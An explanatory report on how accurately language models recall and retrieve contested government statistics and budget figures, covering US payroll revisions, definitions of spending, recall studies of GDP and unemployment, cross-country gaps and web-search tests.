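# How Reliably Language Models Report Contested Government Statistics and Budget Figures

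## What makes a government figure contested, and what counts as a right answer?

An official statistic is a figure that a government or international body publishes under a stated method. Examples include the unemployment rate, the size of a national debt, and the amount a country paid out in foreign aid last year. Many people now get such figures from a chatbot, a program that answers questions using a large language model, which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data* (Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), written for a committee of US government statisticians, urged agencies to test chatbots with questions about figures such as recent unemployment rates and to document errors in the answers.

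A contested figure is a quantity for which sources with a political stake publish or promote different values. Typical examples are job growth, war deaths, aid totals and the cost of a tax law. Answers about these quantities are hard to check because several numbers can each be correct under some reading of the question, and a correct number can go out of date. For example, a figure for the jobs a country added in May can be correct in July and out of date in August.

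### The parts of a complete figure

A number such as 73,000 is of little use by itself. To interpret it, a reader also needs the definition (what the agency counted), the scope (which people, places or activities the count covers), the unit, the reference period (the time the figure describes, not its publication date), the vintage (the version published on a given date, before or after revision) and the source. Changing any of these can change the number, often by a lot.

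A government figure can depend on the definition used. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a slide presentation from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives the example of a chatbot that put government debt at 117.1 percent of the economy. That matched neither of the IMF's published values, which were 123.256 percent for gross debt (everything the government owes) and 97.594 percent for net debt (gross debt minus the financial assets the government holds). The United States has a similar pair of measures. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, mostly uses "debt held by the public", while "gross debt" adds what the government owes to its own accounts, such as the Social Security trust funds.

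One word in a definition can even turn a gain into a loss. Statisticians adjust monthly job figures to remove patterns that recur every year, such as ski resorts opening and closing. With that adjustment, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that measures employment, first estimated that employers added 73,000 jobs in July 2025. Without it, the Bureau estimated a loss of 1,066,000 jobs for the same month.

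Scope can change a figure in much the same way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *The Employment Situation* (2026) that US payrolls grew by 130,000 jobs in January 2026. Private payrolls grew by 172,000, but the total was smaller because governments shed 42,000 jobs.

The Bureau prints its employment tables in thousands, so a cell that holds 19 means 19,000 jobs. It also prints the level of employment (about 159 million in May 2025) next to the change from the previous month, and a reader or program can mistake one for the other.

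Unclear reference periods cause problems mainly with budget figures. The US government's fiscal year 2021 ran from October 1, 2020 to September 30, 2021. "Spending in 2021" could therefore mean spending in the fiscal year or the calendar year, each of which includes three months that the other doesn't.

The source matters partly because a reader who knows which table a figure comes from, and what day the table was published, can look up the definition and the unit. Hoppe and colleagues want agencies to go further and send descriptions, units and the time of the last update with every number a computer requests.

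### Money allowed, money committed, money paid

In budget figures, "spending" can refer to three different amounts. Budget authority is the money that a legislature allows an agency to spend. An obligation is a legally binding commitment, such as a signed contract. An outlay is money that the agency actually pays out.

Suppose a legislature gives a health agency $100 million to build clinics. In the first year, the agency signs contracts worth $80 million and pays the builders $30 million. Budget authority for that year is $100 million, obligations are $80 million and outlays are $30 million. In the second year, the agency pays the remaining $50 million on its contracts, so it has $50 million in outlays but no new budget authority. If the law gave the agency only one year to commit the money, the uncommitted $20 million lapses.

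When asked how much the government spent on clinics in the first year, a minister who wants to look generous can cite $100 million in budget authority, and an opponent who wants to show delay can cite $30 million in outlays. Both figures are accurate. Another figure may also be in circulation, because US law separates authorization from appropriation, so an earlier act might have authorized $150 million for the clinics without providing any of it. A chatbot that answers "$100 million" has reported budget authority correctly, but whether that answers the question depends on what the person wanted to know, and most people who ask what a government spent probably mean outlays.

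### An ordinary revision and a dismissal

The part of a figure people most easily overlook is its vintage, meaning which release it comes from, and the US payroll numbers for May and June 2025 show what can happen when they do. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 121,000 businesses and government agencies. The first estimate rests on 10 to 16 days of data collection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025). In 2024, on average, about 60 percent of actively participating employers had reported by the first estimate, 89 percent by the second, a month later, and about 91 percent by the third. Once a year the Bureau also corrects the whole series against unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly every job, in a revision it calls the benchmark.

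The estimates of jobs added, seasonally adjusted, moved as follows.

| Date of publication | May 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | +139,000 | |
| July 3, 2025 | +144,000 | +147,000 |
| August 1, 2025 | +19,000 | +14,000 |
| September 2025 | +19,000 | −13,000 |
| February 11, 2026 (benchmark) | +13,000 | −20,000 |

On August 1, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of job growth for May and June by a combined 258,000 in *The Employment Situation* (2025). It correctly described the revisions as larger than normal. Since 2003, the average gap between the first and third estimates has been 51,000 in either direction, and the eventual gaps for May and June were 120,000 and 160,000. Some revisions have been larger, such as the 437,000 increase to the estimate for November 2021.

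The causes of the revision were routine. According to the Congressional Research Service, nearly half of it came from government employment, mostly in state and local education, where employers often report late. Horrigan, in *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning*, attributes about 40 percent of June's first downward revision to late reports from state and local education. Seasonal adjustment also contributed. The FRED Blog (2025), run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compared the July and August versions using an archive of past releases. In the Bureau's table, the unadjusted figures for the two months fell by 182,000, so recalculated seasonal factors account for roughly 76,000 of the 258,000 total.

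Within hours of the release, President Donald Trump fired the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad", and accused her of having faked earlier figures to help the Democrats in the 2024 election. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation. Erica Groshen, who once headed the Bureau and so has some stake in its reputation, told CBS News at the time that the revisions were "definitely on the large side" but came out of the usual monthly process.

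Better evidence comes from people with less reason to defend the agency. Trump's first choice as a replacement, the economist E.J. Antoni, met opposition from some Republicans, and Trump withdrew the nomination. His next nominee, Brett Matsumoto, testified in June 2026 that technical reasons could explain the larger revisions. When asked whether he had ever believed that the agency faked its data, Matsumoto said he had not (Miami Herald, *Trump nominee to head Bureau of Labor Statistics does not believe data*, 2026). He said this even though a nominee has a strong incentive to avoid contradicting the president. The Senate confirmed him in August by 51 votes to 47 (Mutikani, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, 2026).

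Later estimates are also evidence against the charge that McEntarfer pushed the May and June figures down for political effect. Those figures fell further after she had gone, whereas one would expect them to recover if the charge were true. The February 2026 benchmark, which draws on tax records, then cut job growth for all of 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

### Why sources disagree

Trump offered no count of his own. The competing figures in that dispute were the Bureau's older estimates, which anyone could reconcile by dating them correctly. Other disputes are harder, and it helps to know what kind of disagreement each one involves.

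The sources often measure different things. The Bureau surveys both households and employers, and in July 2025 the household survey showed 260,000 fewer people in work while the employer survey showed 73,000 more jobs. Unlike the employer survey, the household survey includes farm workers, unpaid family workers, domestic workers and many of the self-employed. Part of the gap may also be noise. The Bureau estimates that a monthly change must reach about 600,000 in the household survey, or 136,000 in the employer survey, to be statistically significant. Neither July change was that large, though a partisan could still base a headline on either.

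Sources can also measure the same thing by different methods. *January 2026 Employment Update* (2026), from the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, gives two estimates of private jobs added that month: 172,000 from the Bureau and 22,000 from ADP, a payroll-processing company. Both estimates cover private employment nationwide, but they use different data. Cost estimates for laws differ for similar reasons. The CBO measures a law against a budget baseline that assumes current law will continue, and by convention it usually leaves out the law's effects on the size of the economy. An analyst who uses another baseline or includes those effects will get a different cost for the same law without making an arithmetical mistake.

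Sometimes a figure is wrong, or accurate but misleading. In the August 2025 posts, Trump wrote that the Bureau had "overstated the Jobs Growth in March 2024 by approximately 818,000". The Bureau did publish that number, but as a preliminary estimate of the coming benchmark revision. *National Employment Benchmark* (Neis, 2026) gives the final revision as 589,000, which was already in the Bureau's series when Trump wrote. The 818,000 was also a correction to the level of employment in March, where errors can build up over many months, not to job growth in that month alone.

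A chatbot should treat these cases differently. Averaging the Bureau's and ADP's figures gives 97,000, a number neither of them published. Presenting the charge of rigged data as one of two equal views gives an accusation without evidence the same standing as a survey of 121,000 employers. Choosing either budget authority or outlays as the correct figure is also a mistake, because they measure different things.

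### Recall, web search and database query

A language model can arrive at a figure in three main ways, and each one tends to lose different parts of it.

With recall, the model answers from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. This works well for stable, famous facts. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, an October 2025 comparison of AI search systems, included 249 questions about the capitals of countries and territories. One system, an OpenAI model that could choose whether to search, never searched and answered every question correctly. The only mistake in the test came from Google's AI Overviews, which gave Atlanta as the capital of the country of Georgia.

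A payroll figure is much harder for a model to recall correctly. The training text may link "May 2025" to 139,000, 144,000 and 19,000, and training does not reliably attach a publication date to each. News coverage also clusters around first releases, so the least accurate vintage may well be the most common in that text. Anything published after the training data ends is missing. The danger is that wrong answers usually look reasonable. In the IMF paper *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose chatbots often return figures that are plausible but incorrect.

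Retrieval means fetching documents or data at the time of the question and answering from them, as in web search. It can supply missing information, but the model must still choose among pages, many of which were accurate when written and are now out of date. The Bureau's July 2025 release, with its figures of 144,000 and 147,000, remained available after the August release replaced those numbers. Other pages were wrong from the start. *BLS data contradicts claims of drastic payroll revisions shows steady job growth* (2025), a web article dated the day of the dismissal, denies that any large downward revision took place and cites the July release as proof. It also cites an unnamed Bureau economist as saying that no single-month revision had come near 100,000 for several years, although the Bureau's table lists a cut of 124,000 for January 2024. A model that retrieved this article and reported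 it faithfully would give a wrong answer and cite a source for it.

Search seems particularly weak on dates. *DelistBench* (2026) tested models on company records, not government data, by asking whether and when firms had left a stock exchange. With web access, the models got the status right in 92 to 97 percent of 1,200 records. For firms that had left, they were 51 to 56 percentage points less accurate on the exact date than on status. More searching may not fix this. *Look It Up* (2025), a study of built-in search in commercial models, found that a single precise search helped with stable facts, while repeated searches on fast-changing subjects had diminishing returns. It recommends feeding live data to the model through outside tools instead.

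A database query is a tool of that kind. The model turns the question into a structured request, often sent through an API (an interface that software uses to request data from a database in a fixed format), and the database returns the stored value. The model never has to generate the number itself. Tebrake and colleagues built the IMF's StatGPT this way, and they say it delivers the exact published figure "every time".

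That promise covers fetching the data but not choosing which data to fetch, and the evidence on choosing is discouraging. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing database queries against more than two thousand tables from Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office. The columns hold codes whose meanings are given in separate documentation. To count pupils at "small Roman Catholic primary schools", for instance, a model has to find the right table, discover that "small" corresponds to a category for fewer than 101 pupils, and use that category's code. Definitions also vary between tables. "Green energy", for example, includes biomass fuel in one table but not in another. When models had to both find the table and write the query, the highest share of fully correct results was 10 percent in English, from GPT 6,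 and 5 percent in Dutch, from Qwen 3.8. On a looser score that gives credit for coming close to the right data, the best result was 0.62 out of 1.

The models often retrieved cells close to the right ones, but rarely exactly the right ones. The percentages would probably be higher for a well-documented API with a handful of series, which is easier to use than these tables. But an incorrect query can return a real official figure that answers a different question, and a user is less likely to notice that than an invented figure.

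### What a right answer contains

A right answer therefore gives a value that matches a named source and states the definition behind it. It also gives the period the value covers and its vintage (the data release it comes from), and mentions any serious rival figure.

Suppose someone asks in December 2026 how many jobs the United States added in May 2025. A good answer is that employers added 13,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' seasonally adjusted count of nonfarm payrolls, as revised in February 2026. It would also include the Bureau's earlier figure of 144,000, which stood until August 2025, because people still quote it and a reader who half remembers it will otherwise suspect a mistake. It need not list every estimate, or treat the claim that the figures were "rigged" as a rival estimate, since that claim came with no number. How to weigh rival figures and how to score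 partly correct answers are separate problems.

Even this answer is temporary. Continuum Economics, in *U.S. March 2026 Non-Farm Payroll Benchmark Revised Down by a Marginal 79k*, expects the next benchmark to enter the series in February 2027 and probably to lower the figures for the second and third quarters of 2025 again. The newest figure also isn't always the right answer. If someone asks what the Bureau reported about May on the day Trump dismissed its commissioner, the right answer is 19,000, regardless of later revisions.

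## How well do models remember official figures?

A language model without a search tool can only answer from recall. Researchers test recall by giving a model the name of a statistic and a date, then comparing its answer with the published record. Models do well on famous, slow-moving series for rich countries, but much worse on volatile series, breakdowns by county or population group, and statistics for poorer countries.

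### The Federal Reserve's test

In *Total Recall?*, a 2025 working paper from the US central bank, Crane, Karra and Soto tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from June 2024. They asked it for quarterly values of four US series going back to the 1940s: the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation over the past four quarters, inflation-adjusted growth in gross domestic product (GDP), and growth in industrial production. The model had no access to search. The researchers asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

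They prompted the model to reason step by step and to give a single number even when unsure, because with earlier versions of the prompt it had often given a range or no answer. The study therefore measures the quality of the model's best guess, but can't show how often the model would have declined to answer if it hadn't been told to give a number.

The table gives the root mean squared error for each decade, in percentage points. This measure of typical error counts large misses more heavily than small ones.

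| Decade | Unemployment | Consumer prices | GDP growth | Industrial production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0.67 | 1.41 | 4.37 | 14.66 |
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1960s | 0.11 | 0.38 | 3.12 | 7.41 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1980s | 0.12 | 0.91 | 2.36 | 5.25 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2000s | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 2.77 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

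The model recalled unemployment and consumer prices closely, although its inflation figures before the 1990s were often half a percentage point to a full point too high. It recalled GDP growth less accurately. Its error of about one percentage point is large for the 2010s, when growth averaged a little over 2 percent. The model's GDP figures rose and fell with the business cycle but missed many quarterly swings, and its industrial production figures missed nearly all of them.

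The economy was more volatile in the early decades, and a model that gives smoothed-out answers will miss by more when the true series jumps around. Crane and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the larger errors in those decades to a lack of old text in the training data.

Accuracy also fell for the most recent figures. Errors for most of the series roughly doubled over the year before April 2024, when the model's training data ended. One likely reason is that books and academic papers about a period appear months or years after it. When asked about quarters after April 2024, the model gave forecasts, which followed a smooth trend and missed the weak GDP figure for early 2025.

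### How blending produces a figure that nobody published

The model's GDP errors followed a pattern. Agencies revise their first estimates of GDP growth, as they do job figures. Crane and colleagues asked the model for the first estimate and the fully revised figure in separate prompts, and checked which published numbers best predicted its answers for 1980 to 2019.

When the model was asked for revised GDP, knowing the first estimate noticeably helped to predict its answers, which wouldn't have happened if its errors were only random. The best-fitting weighted average put 59 percent of the weight on the revised figure and 41 percent on the first estimate. When the prompt asked for the first estimate, the weights were 66 percent on the first estimate and 34 percent on the revised figure. Specifying which figure was wanted moved the answers only part of the way toward the right number, probably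 because much of the training text discusses GDP without a clear date.

The second error is mixing figures from neighbouring periods, and the evidence for it is weaker. Crane and colleagues told the model to ignore all data from after the quarter in question, then calculated how far growth in the next quarter differed from professional forecasts. If the model had followed the instruction, its errors should have been unrelated to that later difference.

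A simple comparison found no connection between the model's figure for the current quarter and growth in the next quarter. A connection appeared when the researchers controlled for growth in the current and previous quarters and for forecasters' expectations. When growth in the next quarter was one point higher than forecasters expected, the model's figure for the current quarter was 0.27 points higher in 1960–1989 and 0.16 points higher in 1990–2024, excluding the pandemic year 2020. With 2020 included, the connection disappeared. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

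An example with invented numbers shows what the two errors can do together. Suppose an agency first reports that the economy grew by 0.5 percent in the second quarter, and later revises that to a fall of 1.0 percent. Someone asks a model for the revised figure, and the answer gives 40 percent of the weight to the first estimate and 60 percent to the revision:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1.0) = −0.4

Now suppose growth was 3.0 percent in the first quarter and 2.2 percent in the third, and the agency never revised either figure. If the answer gives 80 percent of the weight to the second quarter and 10 percent to each neighbour, the result is:

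0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.2

The model answers that the economy grew by 0.2 percent. The agency never published that number for any quarter, and the revised record shows a contraction. But 0.2 percent is an ordinary GDP figure, so it would not make a reader suspicious.

The model may not do this arithmetic. The weights describe a pattern across many quarters, and each answer in the analysis was the average of ten runs. Individual GDP answers for the same quarter typically varied by about 0.8 points. If the model gave the first estimate in four runs and the revised figure in six, the average would look like a blend even though every answer was a published number. A person who asks once may therefore get an invented figure or a real one from the wrong release, and can't easily tell which.

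Models are also vague about when figures came out. For each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked the same model to name the latest data available for 13 monthly indicators. On 20.2 percent of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator named data that no agency had released yet. Out-of-date answers were even more common. Recall is therefore a poor way to find out what an agency had reported by a given day, such as the day of a political dispute.

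Claude Sonnet 3.5 is long out of date, and its exact error rates are a poor guide to current models, but newer models still have trouble with dates. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) told newer models, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to forecast US growth as if from a past date and to ignore everything they had learned about later events. None passed the first test of whether they could do this.

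### A study that found nearly exact recall

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found far better recall than the Federal Reserve study did. They wanted to show that models memorize economic data, which would make past years useless for testing their forecasting skill. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2023, for US figures from January 1990 onward.

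The average error was 0.03 percentage points for the unemployment rate, 0.04 for inflation and 0.15 for GDP growth. For monthly changes in payrolls, it was 0.00 percent between October 2014 and September 2023 but 66 percent over the whole period since 1990, though percentage errors grow very large in months when the true change is close to zero.

The model was far less accurate for the months after its training data ended. Its average payroll error rose to 97 percent, yet it gave a number for all 17 months. Some scoring methods penalize such guesses, but to a user they look much like the accurate figures for earlier months.

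The two studies roughly agree on unemployment and disagree mainly on GDP, partly because Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for the earliest estimate of GDP growth. The Federal Reserve study also found that Claude recalled first estimates better, with a typical error for the 2010s of 0.55 points, compared with 1.07 for revised figures. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also used a plain average of the errors, which gives large misses less weight than the Federal Reserve study's measure does. Their data begin in 1990, which leaves out the decades where Claude did worst.

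These differences probably don't explain everything. Crane and colleagues suspect that the model or the prompt also mattered, but they didn't compare models because they had no easy access to OpenAI's. Their prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, which may have led Claude to work out an estimate when it could have recalled one.

A model that remembered every first release perfectly would still give users outdated figures where an agency has since made large revisions, as happened with the US job numbers for May 2025.

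Some apparent recall is informed guessing. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave seven small and mid-sized open models only a date and asked whether the first estimate of US growth for that quarter was above 2 percent. They compared these with models trained only on text from before fixed dates. The score was the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so random guessing should give 0.5. Models that couldn't have seen most of the outcomes still scored as high as 0.64, apparently because some eras had more strong quarters than others.

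Six of the seven open models beat their main comparison model, so they remembered something, but mostly which years were strong. When quarters were compared within the same year, scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, and there were too few comparisons to distinguish memory from luck. That would fit a model that recalls the general state of the economy and fills in the quarter.

### Counties and companies

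The national unemployment rate is close to the best case for recall because news reports repeat it every month, while far less text mentions the rate in a particular county. In *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026) built a benchmark of more than 12,000 questions from census data, local news and social media. On the structured data tasks, they found deep limitations in how models handled numbers and in how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

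*Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England paper by Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), suggests that models hold more information about such places than their answers show. The researchers gave open models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They recorded the number that the model wrote next and saved the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. Hidden states are long lists of numbers that a model produces as it processes a sentence and uses to work out the next word.

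They then fitted a linear regression to predict the true statistic from the hidden state, giving it the right answers for some places and testing it on others. The US counties used for testing were always in different states from those used for training, so the regression couldn't succeed just by learning what was typical of a state. The data covered 3,142 US counties, regions in Britain, Germany and the wider European Union, and 1,986 US companies.

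The written answers matched or beat the regression on common statistics such as population and unemployment, but the regression did much better on obscure ones, such as the share of a county's mortgages at least 90 days overdue. Buckmann and colleagues scored both methods by how well they ranked places from low to high, with 1 being a perfect ranking. For US counties and companies, the regression's average lead was 0.16 with Llama 3 models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Across all the datasets, the regression beat the 8-billion-parameter model's written answers on most statistics with just 25 known values to learn from.

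The written answers often clustered on a few values, as if the model drew on a handful of stock figures for overdue mortgages. Letting a model reason at length did not consistently improve its answers. In one answer about mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, the reasoning model gave the national rate of overdue loans as around 3 to 4 percent in one place and around 1.8 percent in another.

The regression is of limited use for official figures. It ranked places well but didn't reproduce exact values, and someone had to supply true values to train it. Developers of the leading commercial models also don't give users access to the hidden states it requires. The finding does help to explain why a wrong county figure can seem reasonable, because the model may encode whether a county is rich or poor without encoding the actual number.

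### Shares of a population

Many political arguments are about shares, such as the proportion of people in some group who have health insurance. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested how well models know such shares, using 169 tasks from ten US datasets, most of them from federal agencies. They asked each model questions such as whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". They also asked for the percentage directly.

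A score of 100 means that the model's figures are statistically indistinguishable from the survey's, and a score of 0 means that they are no better than an uninformed guess. Suppose 20 percent of a group would truly answer "yes". The authors allow two uninformed guesses here, 50 percent and 0 percent. The closer guess, 0 percent, misses by 20 points. A model that estimates 30 percent misses by 10 points, which is half the error, so it scores about 50.

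With the first method, the best open models averaged 22 on tasks that split the population by one characteristic, such as age, and 17 on tasks that combined two to five. Asking for the percentage directly raised these scores to 41 and 33. On 63 of the harder tasks, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, did better than the open models but still poorly. A rule that gives every group the overall national average scored 46 on those tasks. Every model would have scored close to zero if the scale's zero point had been set at that rule's level.

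A model may recall a national rate but estimate poorly how it differs between, say, older women and younger men. In a small trial, GPT-4.1 was given web access for 11 tasks on which it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all of them again. Perhaps no web page lists these breakdowns, since someone often has to calculate them from a survey's raw records.

### Differences between countries

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024), the first large comparison of recall across countries, is now dated. It asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, including population, unemployment and carbon emissions, for about 200 countries. It measured error as the gap between the model's answer and the true value, divided by the larger of the two, so answering 50 when the truth is 100 gives an error of 0.5.

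The average error was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa. Even the best model had an average error of 0.19 across all countries. The 650 answers that cited the World Bank had an average error of 0.465, no better than the rest. Answers from 13 of the 20 models came closest to data from 2021, so their figures were already slightly old. Adding web retrieval to one model cut its error from 0.42 to 0.23 and nearly removed the gap in error between rich and poor countries.

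Newer models still recall Nigerian statistics much less accurately than British or American ones. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models the same 100 questions about population and health statistics for Nigeria, Britain and the United States. In English, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 each got 28 percent right on Nigeria, and Grok 4.6 got 29 percent. These three models scored between 66 and 79 percent on the British and US versions, so they got at least a fifth of the figures wrong even for two of the best-documented countries in the world.

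Language explains only a small part of the Nigerian result. Accuracy averaged across the eight models fell by 9 points when the questions were in Yorùbá, and letting the models reply in English recovered almost none of that loss. The models mostly lacked the figures in any language. The size of the gap is less certain than it looks because 81 of the Nigerian answers come from a single survey report, so a model's score depends largely on whether it had learned that report.

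Poor recall of official statistics seems to extend beyond Nigeria. Afolabi and colleagues built similar English question sets for all 54 African countries and tested their best-performing model on them. It correctly answered 96 percent of the questions about culture and 98 percent of those about politics, but only 26 percent of those about statistics.

The reason for the Nigerian gap is less clear. Afolabi and colleagues argue that online prominence can't explain it, because models did no better on the United States than on Britain, whose online presence is much smaller. This isn't conclusive, because both countries may have so much coverage that more makes little difference. *ListQA* (2026), which tests general facts from Wikipedia, also found the weakest recall for Africa and Asia in every model family and size tested, and attributes it to thin coverage in training data. Many contested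 figures, such as aid received and war deaths, concern countries in these regions.

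## How accurate are chatbots that search the web for official statistics?

Web search should prevent many recall errors, because a model can read the figures on a statistical agency's page instead of relying on memory. In tests, chatbots that search the web have done well on headline figures just after their release, but badly on old figures, long tables and figures about particular places.

### The International Monetary Fund's growth table

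Tebrake and colleagues tested ChatGPT and other AI tools on figures that the IMF publishes, and reported the results in March 2026. They asked for a table of economic growth rates from 2018 to 2025 for the G7, a group of seven large rich economies. They told the chatbot to take the data from the latest issue of the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's regular report on the world economy. A complete answer would contain 56 numbers, one for each country in each year.

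The researchers entered the prompt 25 times. Conversable Economist, an economics blog that quotes the paper, gives these results for ChatGPT:

| How the researchers entered the prompt | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| Repeatedly in one conversation, with the latest *World Economic Outlook* loaded | 5 | 14% |

Neither the blog nor the IMF's summary of the paper names the version of ChatGPT or defines a correct response. If the researchers had marked each table as right or wrong, ten tables could only have produced multiples of 10 percent, and five tables multiples of 20. The reported percentages don't all fit that pattern, so the researchers presumably scored something smaller, such as single values or one country's row.

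Rounding could matter too. Tebrake's 2025 slides quote debt figures from the *World Economic Outlook* to three decimal places. If answers had to match at that precision, a growth rate given to one decimal place might count as wrong, though most readers would accept it. A chatbot that used the previous issue of the report would also score lower, even if it copied every number accurately.

The difference between 34 and 17 percent is probably weak evidence about whether asking repeatedly helps. Within one conversation, a chatbot can see its earlier answers and may repeat them, so the ten runs are not independent. A lucky first answer could raise the whole score. The 17 percent comes from ten separate conversations, so it is a better estimate of the accuracy someone would get by asking once.

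The same caution applies to the five runs with the report loaded. They all took place in one conversation, so they are closer to one trial than to five, and they aren't enough to establish that loading the report makes answers worse. But ChatGPT did not get most of the figures right even with the correct report loaded, as one would expect a chatbot to do.

One likely reason is that finding a document and reading a table in it are separate tasks. The chatbot must pick the right table in a long report, then match each number to its country and year. Software that splits a long file into passages can also separate numbers from their column headings. Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, a review of the IMF paper, argues that static tables and spreadsheets make it harder for AI systems to retrieve exact values, and that thin documentation can lead them to the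 wrong series, unit or period. Newer models had similar trouble in *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions about documents. Given the pages they needed as raw PDFs, they got only 36 to 57 percent of answers exactly right.

The IMF has a stake in these results, because the paper presents the IMF's own tool, StatGPT, as the remedy. That stake is no reason to doubt the numbers, but 25 runs of a single prompt are weak evidence for a general accuracy rate. For people who use ordinary chatbots, Tebrake and colleagues suggest starting with a broad prompt, narrowing to one dataset, and only then asking for the figures. This requires the user to recognize the right dataset, which is much of the work a chatbot was supposed to save.

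### Britain's economy in 1973

The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a smaller test that shows more clearly how errors arise. On June 4 and 5, 2025, Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked several chatbots and search tools for the percentage change in UK GDP in each quarter of 1973. They chose a year before the web existed because they assumed few sites would carry the figures. They treated the figures on the website of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistical agency, as correct.

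| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Microsoft Copilot, first run | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Microsoft Copilot, second run | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Google search summary | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 3.7% or 13.2% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
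| DeepSeek | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | −0.6% |
| Duck.ai | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% | −0.2% |

ChatGPT's figures for the first two quarters of 1973 were off by 0.1 points. They came from the ONS page it cited, which held an older version of the series that stopped in 2018. The ONS later revised both quarters but left the two versions online at nearly identical addresses. A reader who followed ChatGPT's link would therefore have found the same official but outdated figures on the ONS site.

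Nellis told Research Live (*Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*) that most of the errors came from old web pages. That explains ChatGPT's answer and perhaps Copilot's first one. It seems a poor explanation for the answers from Perplexity, DeepSeek and Duck.ai, which all missed the surge of about 5 percent in the first quarter. The two ONS versions differ by only 0.1 points for that quarter, so an outdated page would probably still have shown the surge. DeepSeek and Duck.ai gave no citations and may have answered from their training data.

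Google's search summary seems to have made a different mistake. The ONS figures describe the change from one quarter to the next. Multiplying the four changes together gives the growth over the whole year:

1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 ≈ 1.037

The economy was 3.7 percent larger in the last quarter of 1973 than in the last quarter of 1972, and 3.7 percent is one of the two figures that Google's summary gave for the fourth quarter. That figure probably measures growth since the same quarter a year earlier, which is a standard measure but not the one in the question. Google's ordinary search results listed the correct ONS page first.

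Claude gave no figures. The first source it listed was the right ONS page, but it reached only the annual data. The quarterly figures were behind a button that a person would have clicked. Declining was still better than inventing four numbers, as Llama 3.1 did when Nellis and Furness ran it without web access. Llama 3.1's answer for the first quarter ranged from −1.5 to 0.5 percent across four runs.

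Search reduced this instability but did not eliminate it. Copilot answered the same prompt incorrectly, then correctly. Perplexity changed its answer every time. ChatGPT nearly got the answer right, but a day later it declined to give figures and explained how to calculate them. Some of this variation may reflect changes to the products, since Nellis told Research Live that Google's chatbot and search summary agreed when the researchers checked again in September 2025.

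One question, rerun an irregular number of times, can't establish an accuracy rate for any of these tools. The test is more useful for telling apart errors that look alike. Answers of 5.0 percent and 1.2 percent are both wrong by the current ONS figure, but only the first can be traced to an official release.

### Answers to a different question

A larger test shows that accuracy depends on whether the question is general or specific. In early 2026, Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, a US policy research organization, asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash 100 questions about education and work. They wrote the questions from the point of view of people who might use such data, including parents, researchers, careers advisers and congressional staff.

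The researchers sent each question on its own, with no special instructions and only the tools that each model offers by default. This resembles ordinary use, but nothing required the models to search, so some answers may have come from training data instead of the web.

The models were often good at defining a term or describing broadly where to find data. They did much worse when asked for a particular value, such as one school's enrollment or the earnings of one program's graduates, and worse still when asked to write code or produce other materials.

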